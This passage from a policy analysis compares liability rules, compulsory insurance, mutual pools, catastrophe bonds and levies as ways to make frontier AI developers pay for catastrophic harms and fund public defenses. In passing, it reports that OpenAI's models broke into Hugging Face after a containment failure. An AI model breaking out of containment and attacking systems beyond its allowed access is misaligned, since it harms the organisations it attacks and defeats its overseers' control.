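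Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. Patients injured by a hospital shutdown might have a claim, but the hospital could not claim for its lost income. A public insurer that paid for the patients' treatment may be able to claim in their place, which would recover a small part of the public cost. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made fault-based claims against AI companies easier to prove.

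| Law | Who can act | What the developer pays for | Agencies' response costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, in most US states | Victims | Losses they can prove | Usually excluded |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Breaking the act's rules | Excluded |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general | Breaking the act's rules | Excluded |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Attorney general | Breaking the act's rules | Excluded |
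| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals, or insurers in their place | Injury and private property or data | Excluded, apart from some treatment costs |
| For comparison: Oil Pollution Act | Victims and governments | Cleanup and damages, up to a limit | Included |
| For comparison: toxic waste law | Governments and others who clean up | Cleanup and damage to nature | Included |

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand on safe harbors

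In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have created a safe harbor protecting frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have needed a public safety plan and could not have acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and that experts thought it unlikely to pass.

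The bill would have shielded developers from liability only for the most harmful attacks. A careless but not reckless developer could have owed damages for an attack that destroyed $900 million of property but nothing for one that destroyed $1.1 billion. OpenAI argued that the approach reduced serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. But a plan that nobody enforces, like the one in this bill, is a weak substitute for the prospect of paying damages.

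In its June blueprint, OpenAI wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". That rules out unconditional immunity but could allow conditional immunity. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks, but does not specify whether that would include state liability rules.

Anthropic wants state common-law claims, including negligence, to survive any federal law, and it thinks complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favor. The safe harbors it supports would protect companies that share information about threats and defenses. These could help defenders without reducing what a company owes the victims of an attack.

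There are also intermediate options. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a safe harbor for user misuse or, alternatively, a presumption in the developer's favor that victims could rebut with evidence. The toxic waste law exempts releases that a federal permit allows and leaves them to other laws. A similar exemption for approved AI models would preserve negligence claims, but agencies would again be unable to recover their costs.

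### Punitive damages for risks that nobody could compensate

In a February 2026 talk hosted by Harvard College (2026), Weil set out a framework that combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. He wants liability to do more than compensate victims after an attack. He suggests that courts could treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

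Strict liability doesn't help if a catastrophe bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for that risk in smaller cases that reveal it. A company whose model causes a modest, payable harm would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same failure might have caused. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his formula for one victim's share:

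S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which no one could collect damages. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm for which victims could collect. EP measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the risk of uncollectible harm. If precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, EP is 1, and if they cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of that measure across all injuries for which victims could collect.

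In the worked example, an attack with a 0.2% chance of happening each year would cause $30 billion of damage beyond what the developer could pay, so N is $60 million a year. Suppose the model also causes $10 million a year in smaller losses, including $1 million to a hospital in an attack of average relevance. The hospital would receive $1 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages. Across all the smaller losses, the developer would pay $60 million a year in punitive damages, which equals the corrective charge for the $30 billion, so the developer would buy the $40 million safeguard.

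Unlike the charge, these payments come only through lawsuits. A developer that prevented every small incident would avoid the $60 million without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger, so the formula gives extra weight to injuries closely tied to the larger risk. He also accepts, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that his approach works poorly for disasters that are likely to come without warning.

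N is hard to estimate for the same reason that pathogen research is hard to price. In one of Weil's examples, a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life and 8 billion people, the punitive damages would be $80 billion. They would be $8 billion if the jury put the chance at one in ten million, and $800 billion at one in 100,000. Weil suggests using tests of dangerous abilities to set a lower limit on the estimate, and judging the risk by what the developer should have known at the time of release. These steps would make the estimate less arbitrary but would not narrow the range by much.

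American law would also have to change. Punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He therefore thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to adopt the idea. The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution permits few punitive awards above nine times the actual damages, though courts may consider potential harm. The award in the hospital example is six times the hospital's loss. In the extinction example, if victims had lost $10 million in total, the punitive damages would be 8,000 times that.

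The money would go to the plaintiffs. The hospital would receive $7 million for a $1 million loss, while the response team would receive nothing. Several states already take a share of punitive awards, so a legislature could send part of the money to public defenses.

### Making other developers cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one company can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Friedman bases the idea on state funds that require insurers to cover claims that a failed competitor can't pay. A formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue would set each company's share according to how risky it is.

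Suppose there are four equally risky developers, each able to pay at most $20 billion, and an attack through one company's model does $50 billion of damage. That company pays $20 billion and the other three pay $10 billion each, so the victims are paid in full. If the attack did $100 billion of damage, the four could pay only $80 billion. That is 0.5% of the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States, according to an estimate Friedman cites. Replying to a reader who suggested joint liability, Weil similarly noted that it would multiply the money available by less than ten.

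The responsible company still can't lose more than $20 billion, so the $40 million safeguard saves it only $20 million a year, and it would not buy the safeguard on its own. But the safeguard now also saves its three rivals a combined $30 million a year. If they paid $25 million toward it, they would be $5 million better off, and so would the company that installed it. Three companies that already know who would have to pay could make this deal far more easily than hospitals could. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

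Shared liability also gives developers a reason to care about the public defense, which saved the developer nothing in the original example. After an attack, the four companies together would pay $80 billion without the defense and $50 billion with it. If each developer's model had a 0.2% chance of enabling an attack each year, the defense would save them about $240 million a year, three times its $80 million cost. They would have reason to fund it together if the government didn't, though they would still prefer taxpayers to pay.

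Friedman's formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is, so buying a safeguard would not lower a company's share of a rival's bill. A formula based on audited safeguards would reward care directly, though it would be harder to administer. Friedman also considers letting rivals' payments begin before the responsible company is bankrupt, in case it is close to an important safety discovery. That would weaken the company's incentive to take care, and any struggling developer could claim to be close to such a discovery. Requiring the company to repay the money as a loan, as Friedman suggests, would limit this problem.

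Under shared liability, careful companies would pay for harm caused by careless ones, which is unfair in an individual case but gives them a reason to watch their rivals. Friedman accepts that if victims can't prove breach or causation in court against the first company, its rivals owe nothing either.

### How much liability can do

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is convincing for losses that courts can trace and companies can pay, but several practical limits favor the gap-filling view for other losses.

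Courts are slow compared with AI development. The dispute over Flagstaff's $42,000 took almost three years to reach a final appeal ruling. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs obtained an order to release the shooter's conversations ten months after the attack, by which time developers had released several generations of models. Slow judgments can still deter companies that expect them, but a court can't announce its rule in advance, which Weil considers a good reason for a statute.

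Many developers are also beyond a court's practical reach. Attackers already use cheap open models, and some of the most capable come from China. A victim could win a judgment against a foreign company and never collect it. Strict rules for American developers would not affect those attacks, and they might shift some customers toward foreign companies that are hard to hold liable.

Liability could also discourage open research. A university that publishes a model can't monitor its users or withdraw it, and one large judgment could exceed the university's budget. The EU directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, and the strictest duties in the Illinois law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Exemptions like these protect researchers, but criminals can misuse a free model as easily as a commercial one.

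If a hospital ignored a patch for six months before an attack, most American states would reduce its damages to reflect its own carelessness, so it would still have a reason to install patches. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable up to a cap, while also keeping the defense that a victim failed to limit its losses.

Developers might also argue that they were careful because they reasonably expected hospitals to patch and agencies to respond. This argument uses Google's reasoning about the security of its models as a legal defense. A court should take into account defenses that work. But if it accepted the argument without checking whether they did, each public investment in defense would lower the care that developers owed, and a developer could benefit from protections that existed only on paper.

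### Paying for damage and paying for defense

Even a successful lawsuit makes a developer pay only for the damage that the public defense failed to prevent. Suppose an attack through a company's model would do $100 million in damage to a group of hospitals, and a public response team spends $5 million and limits the damage to $40 million. If the hospitals win, the developer owes them $40 million. The team has saved the company $60 million, and taxpayers pay the $5 million under the free public services doctrine.

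A statute like the Oil Pollution Act would add the $5 million to the developer's bill. It would be easiest to start with attacks by a developer's own agents. In cases of misuse by criminals, the agency would have the same trouble proving its case as the hospitals, unless the statute also required the developer to show that it had guarded against foreseeable misuse.

The statute would still not cover the team's training, or its salaries in a year without attacks. Those costs arise whether or not an attack occurs, so there is no incident to base a claim on. The same is true of respirator stockpiles and disease surveillance, which make up much of what Anthropic asked governments to provide.

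## Insurance requirements, from nuclear power to AI

Even if a hospital wins its case against an AI developer, the developer may be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance makes a company arrange the money before anything goes wrong and gives the insurer a reason to check the company's precautions. Farquhar and colleagues wanted laboratories to be required to carry it. American nuclear operators have been subject to such a requirement since 1957, and several proposals for insuring frontier AI developers borrow from it.

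### How nuclear operators insure one another

In the early days of nuclear power, insurers would not cover commercial reactors on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what an operator could owe after an accident and required operators to arrange cover up to that limit. The table gives the amounts as of July 2025 from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

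| Cover | Amount | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Site policy | $500 million per site | The operator, through yearly premiums that average about $1.5 million a site |
| Industry pool | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all | Operators of all 95 participating reactors, but only after an accident that costs more than $500 million |
| Surcharge | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all | The same operators, if a court finds that claims may exceed the site policy and the pool |
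| Further relief | No fixed amount | Taxpayers, if Congress agrees |

The operators' share comes to a little over $16 billion. It covers injuries, property damage and the living costs of people who have to evacuate, even if sabotage caused the accident. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it also covers the reasonable extra costs of states and cities that respond to an accident, so nuclear accidents are an exception to the free public services doctrine.

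The pool holds no money until an accident happens. Operators then split the excess equally among their reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). After a $10 billion accident, the site policy would pay $500 million and operators would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The operator responsible would owe no more per reactor than the safest operator. It would still lose its plant, but the pool itself does little to reward care directly. The pool does give operators a reason to watch one another, as Friedman's shared liability would for AI developers.

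The site policy rewards care more directly. American Nuclear Insurers, the only group that sells it, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium based on the results.

The system's best-known test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* reports that all of it came from the plant's own liability cover, so other operators paid nothing. Insurers also paid the plant's operator $300 million for its damaged property.

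### Whether the cap is a subsidy

If an accident costs more than the operators' share, the victims bear the rest unless Congress helps. The NRC describes Congress as committed to determining whether more relief is required, so the government backstop is implied. Critics of the act call the cap a hidden subsidy because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents.

The value of that missing cover is the damage above the cap multiplied by the chance that it happens. In a study of how the US government prepares for terrorism losses, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a model of an attack on nuclear plants that would cost more than $240 billion. The act would leave about $224 billion of that uncovered. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 1 in 100,000 for each reactor, the missing cover would be worth about $2.2 million per reactor per year. It would be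 worth about $22 million at 1 in 10,000 and about $224,000 at 1 in a million.

Economists' estimates vary almost as widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that figure to about $2.3 million in 1998. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. For 95 reactors, these figures imply a total subsidy of $57 million to $2.1 billion a year.

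Defenders of the act point out that the public has come out ahead so far, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the system has brought the government modest net revenue. This is weak evidence about the subsidy, because an insurer that charges too little for hurricane coverage also makes money until a hurricane hits.

A better defense of the act is that the pool gives victims of a very large accident more than they could collect from most single operators without it. A utility with $5 billion in assets can't pay $16 billion, whatever the law allows victims to claim. The cap is a subsidy compared with a world in which every operator could pay for everything, but victims do better under the act than they would if a utility went bankrupt. The operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents is still too weak.

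### How insurers pulled back from AI

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they cover AI losses by default. Insurers have started to exclude those losses. A standard clause excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. More than 60 insurers have filed for exclusions this year, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by April, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted one of the broadest, which would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, the company that writes the standard clauses confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

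Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG had no plans to use its own. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI insurance are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market should grow as one did for cyberattacks. Standalone cyber policies still cover security breaches that involve AI, so a hospital with one would not lose its cover just because an attacker used a model. But policies written specifically for AI cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

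Developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks in October 2025, which is 0.6% of the $50 billion of damage in the worked example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can help a company set aside its own money for losses, but it brings in no outside money unless it buys insurance from another insurer.

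Existing policies would also be of little use after the worst attacks. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Insurers have good reasons for caution. They normally rely on customers' losses, such as fires, being independent of one another. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one flaw in a model could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Insurers also know much less than developers about how a model behaves, and they can't easily test one that is available only to selected users, as Claude Mythos Preview was.

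### When insurance makes a company safer

Insurance creates its own moral hazard, because a covered company has less reason to take care. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm on balance only if the company was already taking too little care and the insurer increases that care by more than the cover reduces it. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the paper.

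He gives several reasons to expect AI developers to take too little care. They are racing for market share, and each would rather free-ride on its rivals' safety research, even though an accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters.

Trout was surprised to find that limited assets matter less than these pressures. Using 2025 figures, he judged that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion liability, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company, but that many start-ups could not. The case for compulsory insurance for the largest companies therefore depends mainly on what the insurer makes them do.

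An insurer is more likely to improve its customers' behavior when it specializes in their industry, has a lot of its own money at stake and doesn't have to match a careless competitor's prices. Reducing accidents is also a better investment for an insurer under strict liability than under negligence, where it can save money by hiring lawyers to argue that its customer was careful, a defense that strict liability doesn't allow.

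In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He also gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants, although federal regulation makes their contribution hard to isolate.

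Cyber insurance had a weaker effect on safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow checks on customers and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed more attacks. Trout replies that insurers have recently improved, for example by continuously scanning customers' systems and requiring stronger login checks.

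### A mandate that bars captives

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve little. If the law required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes and compete on price. The largest developers would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own and which have little reason to challenge them.

He proposes requiring insurance only for the few developers at the frontier. Each would carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, including bioweapon attacks and critical infrastructure failures. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a captive with a single owner.

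Price and supply are the immediate difficulties. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

In the worked example, the $40 million safeguard would save an insurer responsible for the first $2 billion an average of $2 million a year in claims. That saving alone would not lead the insurer to require the safeguard. If the insurer passed the saving on, the developer's gain from the safeguard would rise only from $20 million to $22 million, and the developer would still decline it.

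The high premium could change this, because a discount of $20 million, or 10% to 17% of the premium, would persuade the developer to buy the safeguard. An insurer might offer that discount if the safeguard made the risk easier to judge, but the insurer would be giving up $20 million to save $2 million in expected claims.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks the safeguard, and if insurance is mandatory, that developer could not operate. But an insurer that can lose only $2 billion has a weak motive to refuse, even when the potential damage is $50 billion.

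### A mutual insurer owned by developers

Trout proposes that developers insure one another if insurers won't offer enough cover. He repeated the proposal on 22 September 2026 in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani. All three work for AIUC, which Kvist and Dattani co-founded. AIUC sells insurance, standards and audits, so it could gain from the market they want governments to encourage.

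A mutual insurer belongs to its customers. Each developer would pay premiums according to its activity and riskiness, and the mutual would return any surplus. It would set safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared research. No member would control the board. Developers could lend it engineers, which would give it AI expertise that ordinary insurers are short of.

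Nuclear operators have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It provides the $1.06 billion of insurance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each site to carry for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged plant. The NRC added this requirement after the Three Mile Island accident.

A federal law already shields insurers from much of antitrust law, but a mutual insurer formed by AI developers still could not arbitrarily exclude a rival developer. If developers failed to form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government threaten to make insurers provide the coverage jointly, at higher premiums. American Nuclear Insurers is a similar joint arrangement.

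Members of a mutual insurer have good reason to watch one another, since they share the losses and know what to look for. But they also share an interest in low standards. Trout acknowledges that when courts judge carelessness by industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping its standards low. Strict liability would remove this incentive because it doesn't depend on carelessness, so a legislature that wanted a mutual to improve safety would have a reason to change the liability rule too.

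A developers' mutual would also have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. To create a $15 billion pool, five developers would each have to contribute $3 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor. They might also have to find the money just as an AI disaster was driving down their share prices and frightening investors. The nuclear practice of collecting after an accident would be risky for AI, and members would need to set aside more in advance.

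### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money instead. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose a method that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell bonds to hedge funds and similar investors. The company would keep their money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a specified AI disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go toward the losses. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended.

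This structure solves part of the judgment-proof problem because the money exists before the disaster and doesn't depend on the developer's survival. Reti and Weil would also tie the developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices, so a safer company would pay less.

The bond needs a trigger, meaning a rule for when it pays out. A court award of damages would be an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to resources beyond a set threshold, would allow faster payment, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. The bond could also pay out when total AI losses across the industry reach a set level, which would avoid disputes about whose model was responsible but weaken each developer's reason to take care. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by moving money into escrow after a technical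 failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand a return of 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 1% of the damage in the worked example, although Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

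| Type of cover | Yearly price as a share of the cover |
|---|---|
| Typical cyber policy | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Nuclear site policy | About 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe cover, as insurers described it to Trout | 6% to 10% |
| Proposed AI catastrophe bond | 10% to 14% |

Much of the difference is a charge for uncertainty. Reti and Weil suggest that weak demand for the bonds would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers think. Demand could also be weak because investors don't understand the bonds, or because an AI disaster would probably hit their technology shares at the same time. Trout and colleagues add that someone would still have to assess each developer before investors could price its bond, so bonds can't replace standards and audits.

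### Insurers or hired auditors

A rival approach relies on private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has authorized a voluntary pilot with up to five such organizations.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a developer would usually choose and pay its own auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a favorable rating, and he expects developers to do the same with auditors. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and leave the checking to insurers, because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the claims. The same experts could do the checking, but they would answer to the insurer rather than the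 developer.

Cyber insurance is the main evidence against Weil's argument, because cyber insurers also had their own money at stake and still checked their customers poorly. Weil accepts that having insurers bear the risk isn't enough. He also wants developers to keep paying part of each loss, and insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

Weil also concedes that his argument fails for the rarest disasters. An insurer can be judgment-proof too, so the risk of such a disaster barely affects the premium it charges. For these risks, he would make insurers publish their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some direct government oversight.

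But Weil expects insurance to help indirectly, because tighter security, containment and monitoring prevent ordinary losses as well as catastrophes. Suppose the safeguard in the worked example also saved the insurer $18 million a year in ordinary claims, and the insurer passed on all its savings. The developer's total gain would then reach $40 million, enough to pay for the safeguard. His argument depends on how much the precautions against ordinary and catastrophic losses overlap. The overlap looks large for the Hugging Face attack, which began with a containment failure. It may be small for filters against biological weapons advice, which prevent few everyday claims.

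CSIS favors licensed auditors because insurers can't price risks they can't observe. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the auditing model, sponsored the CSIS report, but the argument is sound. Insurance and auditing are also compatible if the insurer chooses the auditor.

### Pricing crime and paying for the worst losses

Engineers can study how often a reactor's parts fail, but criminals choose their targets and change their methods when defenses improve. Insurers learned from the attacks of 11 September 2001 that they had badly mispriced the risk of deliberate attacks. They lost $32.5 billion and quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects and commercial flights stalled because lenders required insurance that was no longer available.

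AI makes attackers' past behavior an even poorer guide to future attacks. The insurance broker Gallagher Re found that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

Trout's review of past cases suggests that insurers do reasonably well with a danger they know they are covering, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but badly with dangers they haven't thought about. Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy based on an annual US Treasury exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires most insurers to estimate what they would pay. The 2026 scenario combined a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centers with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The whole program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

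A similar exercise for AI would help insurers notice what their policies cover and how much one event could cost them. They could not set a premium from it alone, because a premium also depends on how likely the attack is, and the exercise assumes that it happens.

Private insurers might cover $20 billion in losses for one company. They could have absorbed the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which was about $10 billion worldwide. But Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 800 times what insurers might cover. Only a government could offer a meaningful backstop for losses that large.

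Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and after an attack they first pay claims up to a deductible based on their premiums. The government then pays most of the remaining losses above a threshold. If total insured losses stay below a second limit, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance, which businesses across the economy would pay. Taxpayers could bear most of the cost of the largest attacks. Under the same system for AI, restaurants and shipping companies would help pay for damage caused by the misuse of a model.

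CSIS and Trout and colleagues therefore prefer the nuclear structure, in which developers pay through their own insurance and a common pool before the government pays anything. CSIS would have Congress prepare a backstop now but wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect. CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear comparison is weak in one respect. Reactors are at known sites, while an AI failure could cause scattered losses at thousands of businesses, so a law would have to define precisely which losses count.

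A free backstop would subsidize developers as the nuclear cap subsidizes operators. In the worked example, a promise to cover the $30 billion that the developer can't pay would be worth $60 million a year. Without the promise, the victims would bear that cost, so a backstop helps them but doesn't make the developer more careful.

The government could charge for the promise, as Trout has suggested, and spend the money on safety. If the charge fell when the developer added safeguards, it would work like a corrective charge. But officials would have to estimate the same probabilities that insurers find too uncertain to price.

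### Whether premiums would pay for shared defenses

Early fire insurers paid for firefighting because it reduced their own claims. From the late 1600s, London's insurers ran their own fire brigades, and in 1833 ten of them merged their brigades into one. In Philadelphia, Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual insurer in 1752 that encouraged building in brick and improved firefighters' equipment, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. Because fire spreads from house to house, an insurer that covered much of a street got back much of what it spent on a fire engine through lower claims, and uninsured neighbors benefited too.

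Insurers paid for fire brigades only while it was worth the cost. After a warehouse fire in London's Tooley Street caused enormous losses in 1861, the insurers asked the government to take over firefighting. A public brigade replaced theirs in 1866.

An AI developer's insurer would save much less from a shared defense, because it pays only what the developer owes and only up to the policy's limit. In the worked example, an insurer with a $2 billion policy would pay $2 billion with or without the public defense, so it would gain nothing by contributing to the defense's $80 million yearly cost. A $15 billion industry pool would also pay out in full either way.

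Insurance is a more promising way to fund defenses against smaller attacks. In the earlier example of a response team that limited the damage to a group of hospitals, the developer's insurer would save $60 million if the developer were liable. Premiums could therefore plausibly help pay for incident responders or faster repairs to open-source software. They are unlikely to pay for disease surveillance or respirator stockpiles, which matter most in disasters that cause far more damage than any policy would cover.

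A mutual that covered every major developer would be a better source of money than competing insurers, which would free-ride on one another's spending just as developers do. At Trout's prices, five developers with $2 billion of coverage each would pay a combined $600 million to $1 billion a year. The mutual would need to keep most of that for claims, but even 5% would provide $30 million to $50 million a year for shared defenses.

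The closest modern equivalents of the fire insurers are the companies that insure hospitals, banks and factories against cyberattacks. They pay when a customer's systems fail, whether or not anyone can prove that a developer was at fault, so they have more to gain from a good response team. But their premiums come from the potential victims, so if they paid for the defense, hospitals would be paying for protection against a risk that AI developers had increased.

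After the July attack, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to support defenses for the wider community. CSIS reported that OpenAI had not agreed. Liability insurance would normally cover only what OpenAI owed for the damage, not a contribution to shared defenses. Nuclear operators pay for emergency planning around their plants through fees separate from their insurance premiums.

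## Levies that fund a public defense

Lawsuits and insurance would do little to fund disease surveillance or respirator stockpiles. A levy could fund them because it brings in money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Under existing levies, companies that sell flu products contribute to pandemic preparedness around the world, and American nuclear operators pay for federal emergency planning around their plants.

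### How flu companies split the bill

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a flu surveillance network that includes national laboratories in more than 120 countries. The laboratories collect virus samples and look for strains that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers use these viruses to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. Poorer countries complained that they were supplying viruses for vaccines they couldn't afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed that governments would share viruses and companies would give something in return.

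Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network owe a combined $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Governments set the sum at half of the network's 2010 running cost of about $56.5 million. WHO spends the money on preparing for a pandemic, mostly in countries with weak health systems. It doesn't cover the laboratories' everyday bills, which are paid mainly by the governments that run them. Some companies also promise products, and WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* estimates that these agreements have secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

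To divide the bill, WHO sends a questionnaire each year to every company and institution that might owe something. Each company works out its average yearly sales of flu products over the three most recent years and 2009, the year of the last flu pandemic. It then places itself in one of 23 sales bands, each with a weight. A company's share of the $28 million bill is its weight divided by the total of all companies' weights. If the weights added up to 200, a company with a weight of 20 would owe $2.8 million.

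This method raises a predictable total but makes each company's bill depend on everyone else's answers. WHO can't send invoices until it has heard from all contributors. In 2015 it contacted 256 companies and institutions, received 90 replies and identified 39 that owed money. Companies complained to a review group, which reported to WHO in 2016, that their bills changed too much from year to year. Some makers of diagnostic tests thought it unfair to pay every year for a network they rarely used. The reviewers replied that these companies' sales still benefited from past use.

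Companies have paid nearly all of what they owed, although nothing legally obliges them to. In October 2012, industry had not yet paid for its use of the network, according to IP-Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012). The first payments, for 2012, were voluntary and came to $18 million. By June 2023, WHO had collected between 97% and 99% of the total for every year from 2013 to 2021, according to its progress report *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023). The reviewers attributed this cooperation to the companies' part in designing the formula. If a company refuses to pay, WHO can only negotiate, embarrass it publicly or ask its government for help.

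Many companies pay late. Only 52% of the 2022 contribution arrived in the year WHO sent the invoices. In an earlier year, one large company's late payment accounted for most of a shortfall, and WHO had to release money for its projects in stages.

WHO keeps 10% of the money to run the program. It spends 70% of the rest on preparedness and saves the other 30% for the next flu pandemic. In a normal year that means about $2.8 million for administration, $17.6 million for preparedness and $7.6 million for the reserve, before WHO's general overheads. The preparedness money pays for laboratory training, disease surveillance, and help for regulators who have to approve vaccines quickly. In 2025, for example, it supported simulation exercises at five hospitals in Bhutan, according to WHO's *PIP Update July-December 2025* (2026).

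WHO credits this spending with helping countries during Covid-19. By June 2021, 47 of the 48 countries that received help with regulation had authorized at least one Covid-19 vaccine. In the 2009 flu pandemic, 21 countries eligible for vaccines through WHO had not approved or accepted them. The comparison is only suggestive, because Covid-19 was much deadlier and regulators had more reason to hurry. The reserve was less useful because it was only for flu. It held $76.7 million by June 2023, and WHO had never spent any of it. A law that reserved money for attacks using one kind of AI model could have the same problem.

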